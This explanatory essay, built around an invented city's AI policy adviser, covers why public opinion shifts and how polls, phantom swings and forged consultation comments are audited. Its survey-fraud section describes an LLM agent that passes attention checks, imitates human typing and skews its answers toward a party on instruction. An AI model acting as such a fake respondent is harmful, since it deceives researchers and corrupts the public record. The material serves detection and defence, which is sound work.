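# Diagnosing why a public's expressed preferences shift, and how an AI serving that public should respond

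## The four causes of a shift, and why a public-serving AI needs to tell them apart

Public opinion on a policy can shift because people learn a fact, a younger generation replaces an older one, a party leader takes a side, or someone deceives the public. Political scientists and sociologists have worked for decades on ways to separate such causes in survey data. The problem now also matters for AI systems that sort consultation responses, advise governments or follow rules drawn from public input, because these systems have to respond in some way when the public's stated wishes change.

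The council of Eastmere, an invented city, is considering a charge for driving into the centre. It uses an AI adviser that reads the city's surveys and consultation comments and recommends policy in line with what residents want. In one survey, 40% of residents supported the charge, and in a later one with the same wording, 52% did. An adviser that simply follows the majority would now recommend the charge.

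The answer depends on why support rose between the surveys. Perhaps the city published air-quality measurements, and some parents changed their minds after reading that their children's schools stood on the most polluted streets. Then the 52% is a better guide to what residents want than the 40% was, and the adviser has good reason to follow it. Or perhaps hardly anyone changed their mind, but the surveys were taken more than a decade apart, and many older residents who drove everywhere have died while younger ones who cycle have reached voting age. The new figure still counts, since the people living in Eastmere now are the public, but the adviser would be wrong to tell the council that opponents of the charge had changed their minds. If instead the mayor endorsed the charge and her party's voters followed her, the majority may last only as long as the endorsement, and the adviser would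 do well to find out whether those voters still like the charge once they know what they would pay. And if a firm bidding to run the cameras spread invented figures about child deaths, residents need the true figures before anyone treats the 52% as a mandate.

A rise of 12 points is large enough to need explaining. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) compared answers to 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in identical words between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of the questions, opinion never changed by 6 percentage points or more, the smallest change they counted as more than sampling error. Of the 556 significant changes they found, 44% were smaller than 10 points and only 13% were 20 points or more. They concluded that nearly all of these changes followed from slow changes in society or the population, major events, or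 new information in the media. That is encouraging for diagnosis, but a historian working backwards can find a plausible event before almost any shift.

### What people say and what they want

A public-serving AI is meant to act or advise according to the preferences of a whole population rather than one user. Eastmere's adviser is fictional but plausible. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) describes an AI platform that runs rounds of consultation so that residents can help write local transport policy, and *Lost in Translation* (2025) recommends AI tools that help governments interpret large volumes of public input. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses AI that helps design the rules of collective decision-making, and states that researchers are still working on reliable methods for eliciting and aggregating preferences that change over time.

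All such systems work from expressed preferences, which are what people say they want in a poll, a comment, a vote or a conversation. An underlying preference is what they privately want. The economist Timur Kuran, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, calls it preference falsification when someone under social pressure conveys a preference that differs from their private one. A resident of Eastmere who detests the charge but works among cyclists might tell an interviewer that she supports it. If the pressure in her office changed, her expressed preference could flip while her private one stayed the same.

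Kuran's distinction assumes that people have a definite private preference. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, doubt that they usually do. They argue that most people hold a mix of considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, and answer a survey question from whichever few come to mind at that moment. In one panel they cite, Americans answered the same questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services in January and June 1980. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, goes further, concluding that citizens have attitudes but not the kind of preferences democratic theory needs. In surveys he cites from the mid-1980s, 20% to 25% of Americans said that the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63% to 65% said so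 of "assistance to the poor". He sees no sensible way to decide which figure is the public's real opinion.

Page and Shapiro reply, in effect, that a population's opinions are steadier than its members'. One person's random shift towards the charge offsets another's shift away from it, so total support can stay stable while individual answers vary. Wording effects don't cancel out in this way, because they push a whole sample in the same direction. Eastmere's adviser can therefore be more confident in saying that support rose between two identically worded surveys than in saying that a majority "really" wants the charge. Even the rise needs careful interpretation, because recent events affect which considerations come to mind. A month of headlines about traffic deaths could raise support by making one familiar reason more vivid, without giving anyone new information.

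The adviser needs to diagnose shifts only if it should follow some and ignore others. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to follow them all. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in every session over periods of up to two weeks. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, with more changes on the harder cases. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should take up changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention.

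An AI that ignores all change also fails the public. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that an AI fitted to a snapshot of preferences can misrepresent people's longer-term commitments. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled a population in which each person's AI assistant learns their past values and pulls them back towards those values. When circumstances changed and the pull was strong, people kept values that no longer suited their situation, which is known as value lock-in. This result comes from a mathematical model of personal assistants, not from observing a city, but an adviser that kept basing its policy recommendations on a ten-year-old survey would run a similar risk.

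### The four causes

One cause of a shift is new information, meaning that people learn of a fact or event that bears on the question. Page and Shapiro write that reports of birth defects caused by thalidomide and rubella helped make more Americans willing to accept legal abortion.

Cohort replacement is the change in a population's average opinion that occurs as people born earlier die and people born later enter the population. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, points out that public opinion can change this way even if no individual changes their mind. Intracohort change is change over time in the opinions of people born in the same years. Firebaugh separated the two in American surveys on gender roles from 1972 to 1988 and found that both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional attitudes. Cohort replacement contributed steadily, while the contribution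 of intracohort change was erratic from one survey to the next.

Replacement changes public opinion slowly. Suppose that each year 2% of Eastmere's adults die and the same number of young people reach adulthood, and that support for the charge is 45 points higher among the newcomers than among those they replace. Average support then rises by 0.9 points a year (2% of 45), so a 12-point rise takes a little over thirteen years. If the two surveys are a year apart, replacement accounts for less than one point of the change. Migration can change a city's population much faster, so an adviser should check that as well.

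An elite cue is a signal of where a party or leader stands, which followers use to form their own opinions. A cue from a party is called a party cue. The political scientist John Zaller, known for a top-down account of how leaders shape mass opinion, later added that some attitudes, such as those rooted in group interest, are harder for elites to shape. A cue that changes Eastmere voters' views on a road charge might not change their views on an issue tied to their group's interests.

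Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, as distinct from open argument.

More than one of the four causes can contribute to the same shift. Cohort replacement changes who makes up the population, while new information, elite cues and manipulation change people's minds. Part of a rise can come from turnover and the rest from a mayor's speech. A finding of cohort replacement also doesn't explain where the young people entering the population got their views, whether from school, the news or propaganda. Early experience may matter a good deal here. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey compared two models of individual change on 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The results were mixed, but they fitted dispositions that settle early in life better than continual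 updating in light of new information.

Two kinds of survey supply most of the evidence. A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a fresh sample of people each time, as the British Social Attitudes Survey has done in most years since 1983. It shows how a population or group moved but, as the UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* explains, cannot show whether any given person did. A panel survey goes back to the same people, which lets researchers count switches in both directions, though the sample can become unrepresentative as people drop out. *Longitudinal Surveys* (Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf, 2020) calls the total number of switches gross change and the difference between the two dates net change. In Eastmere, a net rise of 12 points could mean that 12% of residents began supporting the charge and nobody stopped, or that 30% began supporting it while 18% turned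 against it.

### Where the causes run together

A cue can carry information. A voter who shares the mayor's values and knows that a transport department advises the mayor learns something from the endorsement even without reading the plan. Page and Shapiro defend this sort of shortcut, arguing that citizens can use cues from leaders and like-minded people they trust to reach opinions that fit their own values, even on quite technical issues. They also concede that they cannot tell from their data, which are totals for the whole public, how far people weigh costs and benefits for themselves and how far they take someone's word. Their category of new information includes televised statements by experts, commentators and popular presidents, many of which another researcher would classify as elite cues. An adviser that used their findings without noticing this would overestimate how much the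 public learns.

The line between manipulation and persuasion is harder still to draw. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. It succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny, according to the test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

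Neither account of manipulation requires a false statement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulators who hide their intentions or use emotional framing to get past deliberate thought. Suppose Eastmere's camera firm had paid for posters of a real child injured by a car, and signed them with the name of a residents' group it had set up itself. Every fact on the posters would be true, but residents would not know who was trying to influence them or why.

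One could object that the injured child is a good reason to support the charge, and that a charity might have put up the same poster openly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence in practice. An adviser cannot know what went on in residents' heads as they passed the poster, but it can look for evidence such as a false figure or a concealed sponsor. Page and Shapiro reach a similar position from democratic theory. They define true preferences as those people would hold with full and accurate information, and call them unknowable because nobody has such information. But where citizens have relied on systematically false or misleading claims, an observer can reasonably infer that their preferences have strayed from their true ones. In their view, a government is no more democratic for obeying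 such preferences.

The adviser could itself cause a shift. If it summarises the arguments for residents before asking what they think, the way it summarises them may change the answers. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

### The order of diagnosis

The adviser should first check whether the measurement is sound, because an apparent change may be a phantom swing, which comes from a change in who answers the survey. Next, it should check whether the expressions are genuine. A forged expression is a comment or survey answer presented as the view of a person who never gave it. Unlike manipulation, which targets residents, forgery deceives whoever reads the consultation, and residents' own opinions may not have changed. The adviser should then ask whether people changed their minds or the makeup of the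 population changed, and finally what changed people's minds.

Checking in this order saves work and avoids explaining a shift that did not happen. Anyone who starts with the mayor's speech will find that it fits the timing of the rise, even if the rise is an artefact of the sample.

Suppose Eastmere's surveys are three years apart. The adviser finds that the later sample contained too many cyclists, and correcting for this removes 3 of the 12 points. It also discards several hundred consultation comments submitted under the names of residents who never wrote them, but this doesn't change the survey figure. Cohort replacement, at 0.9 points a year, accounts for a little under 3 more points. That leaves about 6 points to attribute to the combined effect of the air-quality measurements, the mayor and the camera firm.

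## Survey audits: checking that opinion moved at all

Eastmere's 12-point rise is a difference between two samples, and two samples can differ even when the city's opinion has stayed the same. An audit tests four ways this could have happened. The later sample may have contained more supporters by chance. The question had the same wording both times, but the survey firm may have moved from telephone interviews to a web form. Supporters may have become more willing to answer than opponents, or some respondents may have been fraudsters or bots.

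### Chance

The margin of error that pollsters publish applies to one percentage in one poll. For a sample of 1,000 it is about 3 points, meaning that 95 such polls in 100 should land within 3 points of the figure that interviewing everyone would give. A change between two polls has a larger margin, because chance affects both of them. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula:

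margin of the change = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions giving an answer in the first and second poll, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. If the two polls have equal margins of error, the margin for the change is 1.41 times as large. In Franklin's example, President George W. Bush's approval rating fell from 36% among 1,002 adults in January 2007 to 32% among 1,000 adults in February. The formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,002 + 0.32 × 0.68/1,000), or 4.15 points. The 4-point fall is slightly smaller than that, so chance alone could account for it.

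If Eastmere's surveys each reached 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change is 4.3 points, and the 12-point rise is well above it. If the rise was measured among only 100 parents in each survey, the margin is almost 14 points, and opinion may not have moved at all.

Changes in a lead are noisier still. In an example from Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a candidate's lead grows from 5 points to 8 between two polls that each have a 3-point margin of error, but the margin for that 3-point change is 8 points. Weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population, widens the margin further. Pew also notes that one website listed 590 national polls on the 2012 presidential race, of which about 30 should have missed by more than their margin by chance alone. An AI that reads every poll and reports the most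 striking one will keep reporting flukes. A gradual trend across many polls is better evidence, even when no single step in it is statistically significant.

A poll's published margin of error covers only random sampling error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls that put the real margin at 6 to 7 points. Some of the extra error cancels out when a reader compares two polls from the same firm, since a firm that always reaches too few renters will be wrong by a similar amount each time. The comparison becomes misleading when the error changes between polls. According to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American pollsters' professional association, late polls overestimated Republicans by 0.6 points in 2022 and overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points in 2024. Anyone who measured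 the movement between those elections from polls alone would have been off by about 3.3 points in the Democrats' favour.

### Wording and method

Americans' answers differ by about 40 points depending on whether a question says "welfare" or "assistance to the poor." A change of mode, the way a survey reaches people, is easier to overlook than a change of wording. Pew points out that people may be less candid about controversial opinions when they are talking to an interviewer on the phone. A survey that moved from phone to online could therefore record a rise in an unpopular view that people had held all along.

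Pew Research Center found that 61% of the American organisations that published national polls in both 2016 and 2022 had changed their methods in between, so a trend line that spans those years will often combine results from two different methods. The clean way to switch is to run the old and new methods side by side for one round and measure the gap. Someone reading the results later can't do this and has to treat a jump at the changeover as unexplained.

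### The phantom swing of 2012

Barack Obama seemed to be heading for an easy re-election in 2012 until the first presidential debate on October 3. He debated badly, and the polls turned against him. Among registered voters, Pew had him ahead of Mitt Romney by 51% to 42% on September 12–16 and level with him at 46% on October 4–7. Commentators concluded that millions of people had changed sides.

Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, looked at another question in the same two surveys. The share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% in September to 42% in October, while the share who recalled voting for McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had altered people's memories of their own votes, or the October sample contained fewer Obama voters. Pew had interviewed different people each time, so its data could not show which.

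A panel survey could do this. Gelman and colleagues ran one daily on the Xbox gaming console, collecting 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people over the last 45 days of the campaign. They analysed the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate, who gave about four interviews each. All participants stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they joined. The sample was far from representative, with 93% men and 66% aged 18 to 29, but it was large enough to include more than 5,000 women, several times as many as an ordinary poll.

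The usual remedy for a lopsided sample is post-stratification. The researcher sorts respondents into groups whose share of the population is known from another source, measures opinion in each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its population share. Suppose cyclists make up 30% of Eastmere's adults but 36% of the later sample, and 84% of cyclists and 34% of everyone else support the charge. The raw result is 52% support (0.36 × 84 + 0.64 × 34). Weighting cyclists at 30% lowers it to 49%, which is how the adviser removed 3 points from the rise.

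Sorting people by many traits at once leaves some groups with hardly any respondents. Multilevel regression and post-stratification, or MRP, deals with this by borrowing information across groups. Gelman and colleagues went about it as follows:

1. They divided the electorate into 6,528 cells, one for each combination of two sexes, four racial groups, four age bands, four levels of education and 51 places of residence (the states plus the District of Columbia). One cell held white male college graduates aged 30 to 44 in California.
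2. For each day, they pooled the answers from that day and the three before it, and fitted a regression predicting a person's vote from the five traits. In this model, the log-odds of choosing Obama over Romney equal a common baseline plus one adjustment each for age, sex, race, education and state. A companion regression predicted whether the person chose either man at all.
3. The model treats the adjustments of one kind, such as those for the 51 places, as draws from a single bell curve. This pulls a state with few respondents towards the average, so that a handful of odd answers from Wyoming cannot produce a wild estimate.
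4. They multiplied each cell's predicted support by that cell's share of voters in the 2008 exit poll, and added up the results.

Adjusted in this way, the Xbox data looked just like the media polls. Obama's share of the two-party vote fell by six points in the four days after the debate.

The adjustment failed because it works only if the people who answer in each cell resemble those who don't. The debate made that untrue. For two weeks afterward, Democrats of every age and education level were less inclined than Republicans to take the survey. MRP restored the right number of college-educated Californian men in their thirties, but a larger share of the men in that cell were now Republicans.

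Gelman and colleagues then added party, ideology and 2008 vote to the model, which raised the number of cells to 176,256. The six-point drop shrank to between two and three points, their estimate of the real swing, and Obama kept his lead throughout. The swing came mostly from independents, moderates and people who had not voted in 2008.

Among 12,425 people who answered the survey both the week before the debate and the week after, about 3% changed their choice, after adjustment. Only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched from Romney to Obama. The largest group of switchers left Obama for "other", which included the undecided.

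Participants had stated their party before the debate, so the party used for weighting couldn't change along with their vote. If the analysis had weighted by current party, and everyone who went over to Romney had also started calling themselves a Republican, the weighting would have cancelled out a real swing and produced a flat line. Many surveys have no earlier record of party, so Gelman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only first-time interviews, in which people gave their party and their vote together, and got a similar result. That is reassuring about 2012, when party loyalties were stable, but would be less so during a realignment.

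A second panel supports their account. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, polled a fixed group of 3,666 people each week and paid them two dollars an interview. About 80% responded, compared with under 10% for Pew. In the RAND panel, Obama's two-party share dipped to 51% after the debate, close to the Xbox low of 50%. In Pew's surveys it fell from 55% to 48%.

One objection is that people too dispirited to answer a survey may also be too dispirited to vote, which would make the unadjusted polls a fair guide to the election, if not to opinion. Gelman and colleagues call this speculative and point out that Democrats were back in the sample by the third debate. The objection has less force for Eastmere's adviser anyway, because residents who have stopped answering the phone still count.

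### Phantom swings since 2012

A similar episode occurred in autumn 2018. MysteryPollster's *Another ‘Phantom Swing’?*, by the pollster Mark Blumenthal, describes how SurveyMonkey's weekly tracking poll shifted after a Senate hearing on sexual assault allegations against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. Donald Trump's approval rating rose from 44% to 47%. The Republican share of the sample rose from 38% to 41% at the same time, while approval within each party barely moved. Both the rating and the sample returned to normal by the end of October.

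More than 10,000 interviews a week put the 3-point rise far outside the margin of error. But a large sample makes a phantom swing look more convincing, because it reduces random noise but not bias. Blumenthal also warns against seeing phantom swings everywhere. The cases he knows of followed events that dominated the news for days or weeks, and ordinary political stories probably don't have the same effect on who answers.

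Pollsters have since made much more use of political weighting, which makes steady results harder to interpret. AAPOR found the 2024 polls unusually consistent with one another. It saw no evidence that firms had adjusted their results to match competitors, and thought the likely reason was that so many were sampling or weighting on party and past vote. ABC7 New York's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* also reports that balancing on recalled vote produces fewer outliers than chance should. A steady trend may therefore reflect steady opinion or samples tied to the last election. Most pollsters in 2024 assumed an electorate much like that of 2020, and missed a rise in turnout in counties that had backed Trump. AAPOR concludes that using past vote can improve a poll considerably, but the gain depends on how the firm measures it and allows for changes in who votes.

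### Fake respondents

Reweighting assumes that the respondents are real. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on surveys by the polling firm YouGov. Monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 in England and Wales had apparently risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, according to the Daily Declaration. YouGov drew its respondents from an opt-in panel, which people sign up for, often in return for small rewards. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared these results with surveys that pick people at random. In the British Social Attitudes Survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were churchgoing Christians was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

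The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026, after YouGov admitted that the data were flawed. According to Christian Today's *Christians take stock after withdrawal of Bible Society's ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, the firm had not switched on its filters for duplicate responses, participants outside the UK and people who simply clicked through. The comparison with random samples pointed to a problem that a calculation of sampling error would have missed, because the later survey had more than 13,000 respondents.

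AI could make this kind of fraud cheaper and harder to spot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys automatically. One part reads the web page and imitates human typing, mouse movements and reading times. The other part, a language model, answers as a person of a given age, education, income, state and party, and keeps track of its earlier answers. Westwood ran the program 300 times through 20 of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and bots, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials. When he set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, it nearly always declined.

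He then added an instruction to favour one party. The share of fake respondents backing the Republican in a 2028 presidential race went from 38% to 97% under a pro-Republican instruction, and to 1% under a pro-Democratic one. Their stated party affiliations stayed about the same. Weighting by party, the remedy that worked in 2012, would therefore fail here, because a pollster would find the right number of Democrats in the sample and have no reason to suspect that some of them were fake respondents backing the Republican.

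Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have changed which candidate led in each poll, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Each response cost five cents, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*.

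The numbers are small because the race was close. In Eastmere, adding 21 fake supporters to 1,000 real respondents would turn 49% support into a majority. Faking the whole rise from 40% to 52% would take 250, a fifth of the final sample. An adviser that acts whenever support crosses 50% is therefore much easier to fool than one that responds to the size of a shift.

### How common AI respondents are

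In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that Westwood showed only that an AI agent can complete a survey. They say he conflates three things: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that stay in a commercial panel for months without being detected. He tested the second. To do the third, an agent would have to build a credible account history and pass checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. They also object that he withheld his code, so nobody can reproduce the central result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Rothschild, who also worked on the 2012 Xbox study, once advised Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, and one of his co-authors on the reply works there.

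Prolific funded a direct test, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 from the other, Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The study itself gives 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk and 1% or less for every other platform. Most of the flagged responses were of poor quality, whereas chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the researchers infer that they mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots. They consider careless and dishonest humans a much bigger problem.

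Westwood, who had turned down an invitation to join the study, pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome and said that outsiders cannot verify the findings because the company has not given them access to its detection tool. Both complaints are fair. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, though the others told Retraction Watch that the firm had not paid them. In validation, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people, but the AI surveys came from only five systems, one of which Prolific had built. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so the result may not apply to panels that accept anyone.

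An October 2026 study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues), is easier to check. It tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that humans rarely failed and AI agents often failed. The best test flagged answers entered with too few keystrokes or too even a typing rhythm. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Online, the figure was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

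Two teams, one with a commercial interest and one based in universities, agree that Mechanical Turk is the worst source and that Prolific is fairly clean. They disagree about the platforms in between. Part of the disagreement may come from people who paste in text from elsewhere, which Zhang and colleagues say could trigger their tests. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. A person who asks a chatbot to phrase their answer still has a view, although the wording may not be theirs.

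Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from an expert who knew all their tests, and they never caught it. They are somewhat reassured that it cost $6.23 per survey, against a $1 reward. That should deter people who fake surveys for the money, but it would not deter someone who wants to change the result. At that price, 52 responses cost about $324, though the person would also have to get the accounts onto the panel.

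### Checks an automated reader can run

An AI that reads polls can do much of this audit itself, more consistently than a busy official would. How much it can check depends on what the pollster releases.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the margin of the change, allowing for weighting | Shifts that chance could produce | Any bias, however large; small real shifts, unless there are many polls |
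| Compare question wording, interview mode and source of respondents | Changes of instrument | Changes the firm has not disclosed, such as fraud filters left off |
| Compare the unweighted samples on party, past vote and demographics, then compare opinion within each group | Phantom swings | Differences on traits that nobody asked about; fakes with plausible profiles |
| Look for the same shift in a random-sample survey or a panel | Faults peculiar to one firm or one opt-in panel | Local questions that only one survey asks |
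| Search individual responses for duplicates, odd timing and unnatural typing | Scripted bots and most current AI agents | Agents built to beat the particular tests |

The third check is difficult with only published percentages, and the last is impossible. In its comparison of British religious trends, Pew found that full data were publicly available for all the random-sample surveys but none of the opt-in ones. Opt-in polls may therefore be the hardest to audit, even though they need it most.

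The third check also has a blind spot that more of the same data will not fix. In a phantom swing, the mix of groups changes while opinion inside each group stays the same. If support for Eastmere's charge had risen 12 points among both cyclists and drivers, the adviser could rule out a surplus of cyclists as the cause. But the same rise could come from a real change of opinion, or from a few hundred fake respondents spread evenly across both groups. It could also occur if cyclists and drivers who care about clean air had become more willing to answer, and the survey had never asked about clean air. If the survey used an opt-in panel and nobody else has polled the city, the adviser cannot tell from the figures alone which of these happened. A few hundred interviews at randomly chosen addresses would help more than any further analysis of the old data.

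## Investigations of forged public comments and polls

Consultations are easier to distort than surveys because anyone can comment, rather than only a drawn sample. Suppose Eastmere's council receives 5,000 comments in favour of the road charge. If the camera firm forged them using names from a marketing list, an adviser can correct the record by removing them. But if 5,000 residents wrote in because they believed the firm's invented figures about child deaths, removing their comments would silence them.

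### The Southern California air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject rules to move homes from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, with a target of 90% heat pumps by 2036. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

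The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In an article that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the newspaper reported that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's question about who had paid.

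Klink says he used CiviClick to educate residents about the cost of the rules and make it easy for them to object. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% of them wrote, and the 20,000 emails could have come from an ordinary, if aggressive, campaign.

The district's staff became suspicious because one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted, and several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes how staff examined the language and metadata. Staff then contacted 172 of the listed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

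Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company also denies sending any email without consent. *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), published by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reports that 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate in March 2026. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun. Neither the Attorney General nor the district attorneys appear to have announced one since, and nobody with the power to demand CiviClick's records has publicly tested its account.

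It is also uncertain how much the emails mattered. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge, and some of the opposition was plainly real. Klink counts almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and many of the about 250 people who joined the board meeting objected to the cost.

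### What three denials out of five can support

Three out of five is 60%, which makes it tempting to say that most of the emails were forged. A confidence interval gives the range of true shares that would fit the result reasonably well. Suppose that a share p of all the comments is forged, and that the five people who replied are a random draw from the listed senders. The chance of at least three denials is then

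10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is about 15%, the chance of three or more denials is 2.5%, so three denials would be surprising if p were any smaller. If p is about 95%, the chance of three or fewer denials is also 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%, or 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 comments.

Even this range is too narrow, because the five chose to reply. Someone whose name was used by a stranger has a good reason to answer, while someone who did send the email may ignore the question, which would make 60% too high. If a forger used dead email addresses, nobody would reply from them, which would make 60% too low. With no assumption about the 167 people who didn't answer, the share of forgeries among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Denials can also be wrong, since a person who clicked through a form months earlier may have forgotten it.

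The district rightly concluded that it could not judge the authenticity of the whole batch. Its sample was large enough, since the margin of error would have been about 7 points if all 172 people had replied and 60% had denied writing. Writing to 2,000 more people at the same response rate would have brought in about 58 replies with the same bias. Staff would have learned more by telephoning or visiting some of the people who had not answered.

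Even if the board had known exactly how many emails were forged, it would not have known what the region wanted. If 95% of the 20,000 emails were forged, the remaining 1,000 would still be far more than the agency normally receives. If all of them were real, they came from about 0.1% of the population, and a campaign had picked those people as likely to object.

### Net neutrality

A much larger case did lead to an official investigation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments and repealed the rules that year.

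New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, published her findings four years later. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, at about 50 cents each. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments that also supported it.

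The two sides forged nearly equal numbers of comments, but an analyst can't count on forgeries to cancel out as random errors do, because forgers choose how many to submit. Here the balance depended on how long one teenager persisted and how much one industry spent. Removing the fakes left only about 4 million comments.

Broadband for America hired lead generators, companies that collect the contact details of possible customers, to sign up real people for the industry campaign by offering gift cards and sweepstakes. Nearly all of these companies instead made up the responses, according to James's report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Some copied names and addresses they already held, and one used details stolen in a data breach. The Independent reports that two of the firms, working separately, each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people.

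James found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though she criticised the organisers for ignoring red flags and hiding the industry's role. A sponsor can therefore wrongly believe that its campaign is genuine, so an adviser cannot establish whether it is by asking the sponsor. A contractor that has promised a certain number of comments has a motive to invent them. Klink has said that CiviClick guaranteed its results in advance, which creates the same motive but is not evidence that anyone invented comments.

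Three of the lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more later agreed to pay $615,000. The penalties totaled slightly more than the whole campaign had cost, but they came years after the repeal.

The forgers were careless. Fortune (2018) describes many comments with identical wording and temporary or duplicate addresses, and half a million sent from Russian email accounts. Anyone who checked for these signs in 2017 could have seen that something was wrong before the vote.

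### Polls that nobody conducted

Forging a poll takes less work than forging comments, because one invented percentage stands in for hundreds of people. In August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies posted at least three polls, covering the races for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada and for mayor of Los Angeles. Mayor Karen Bass shared the one that put her about 12 points ahead and said her campaign was gaining momentum. When a reporter began asking questions, Median Strategies admitted it had made up the results. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old graduate, then said he had done it alone to see whether fake polls could spread, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*.

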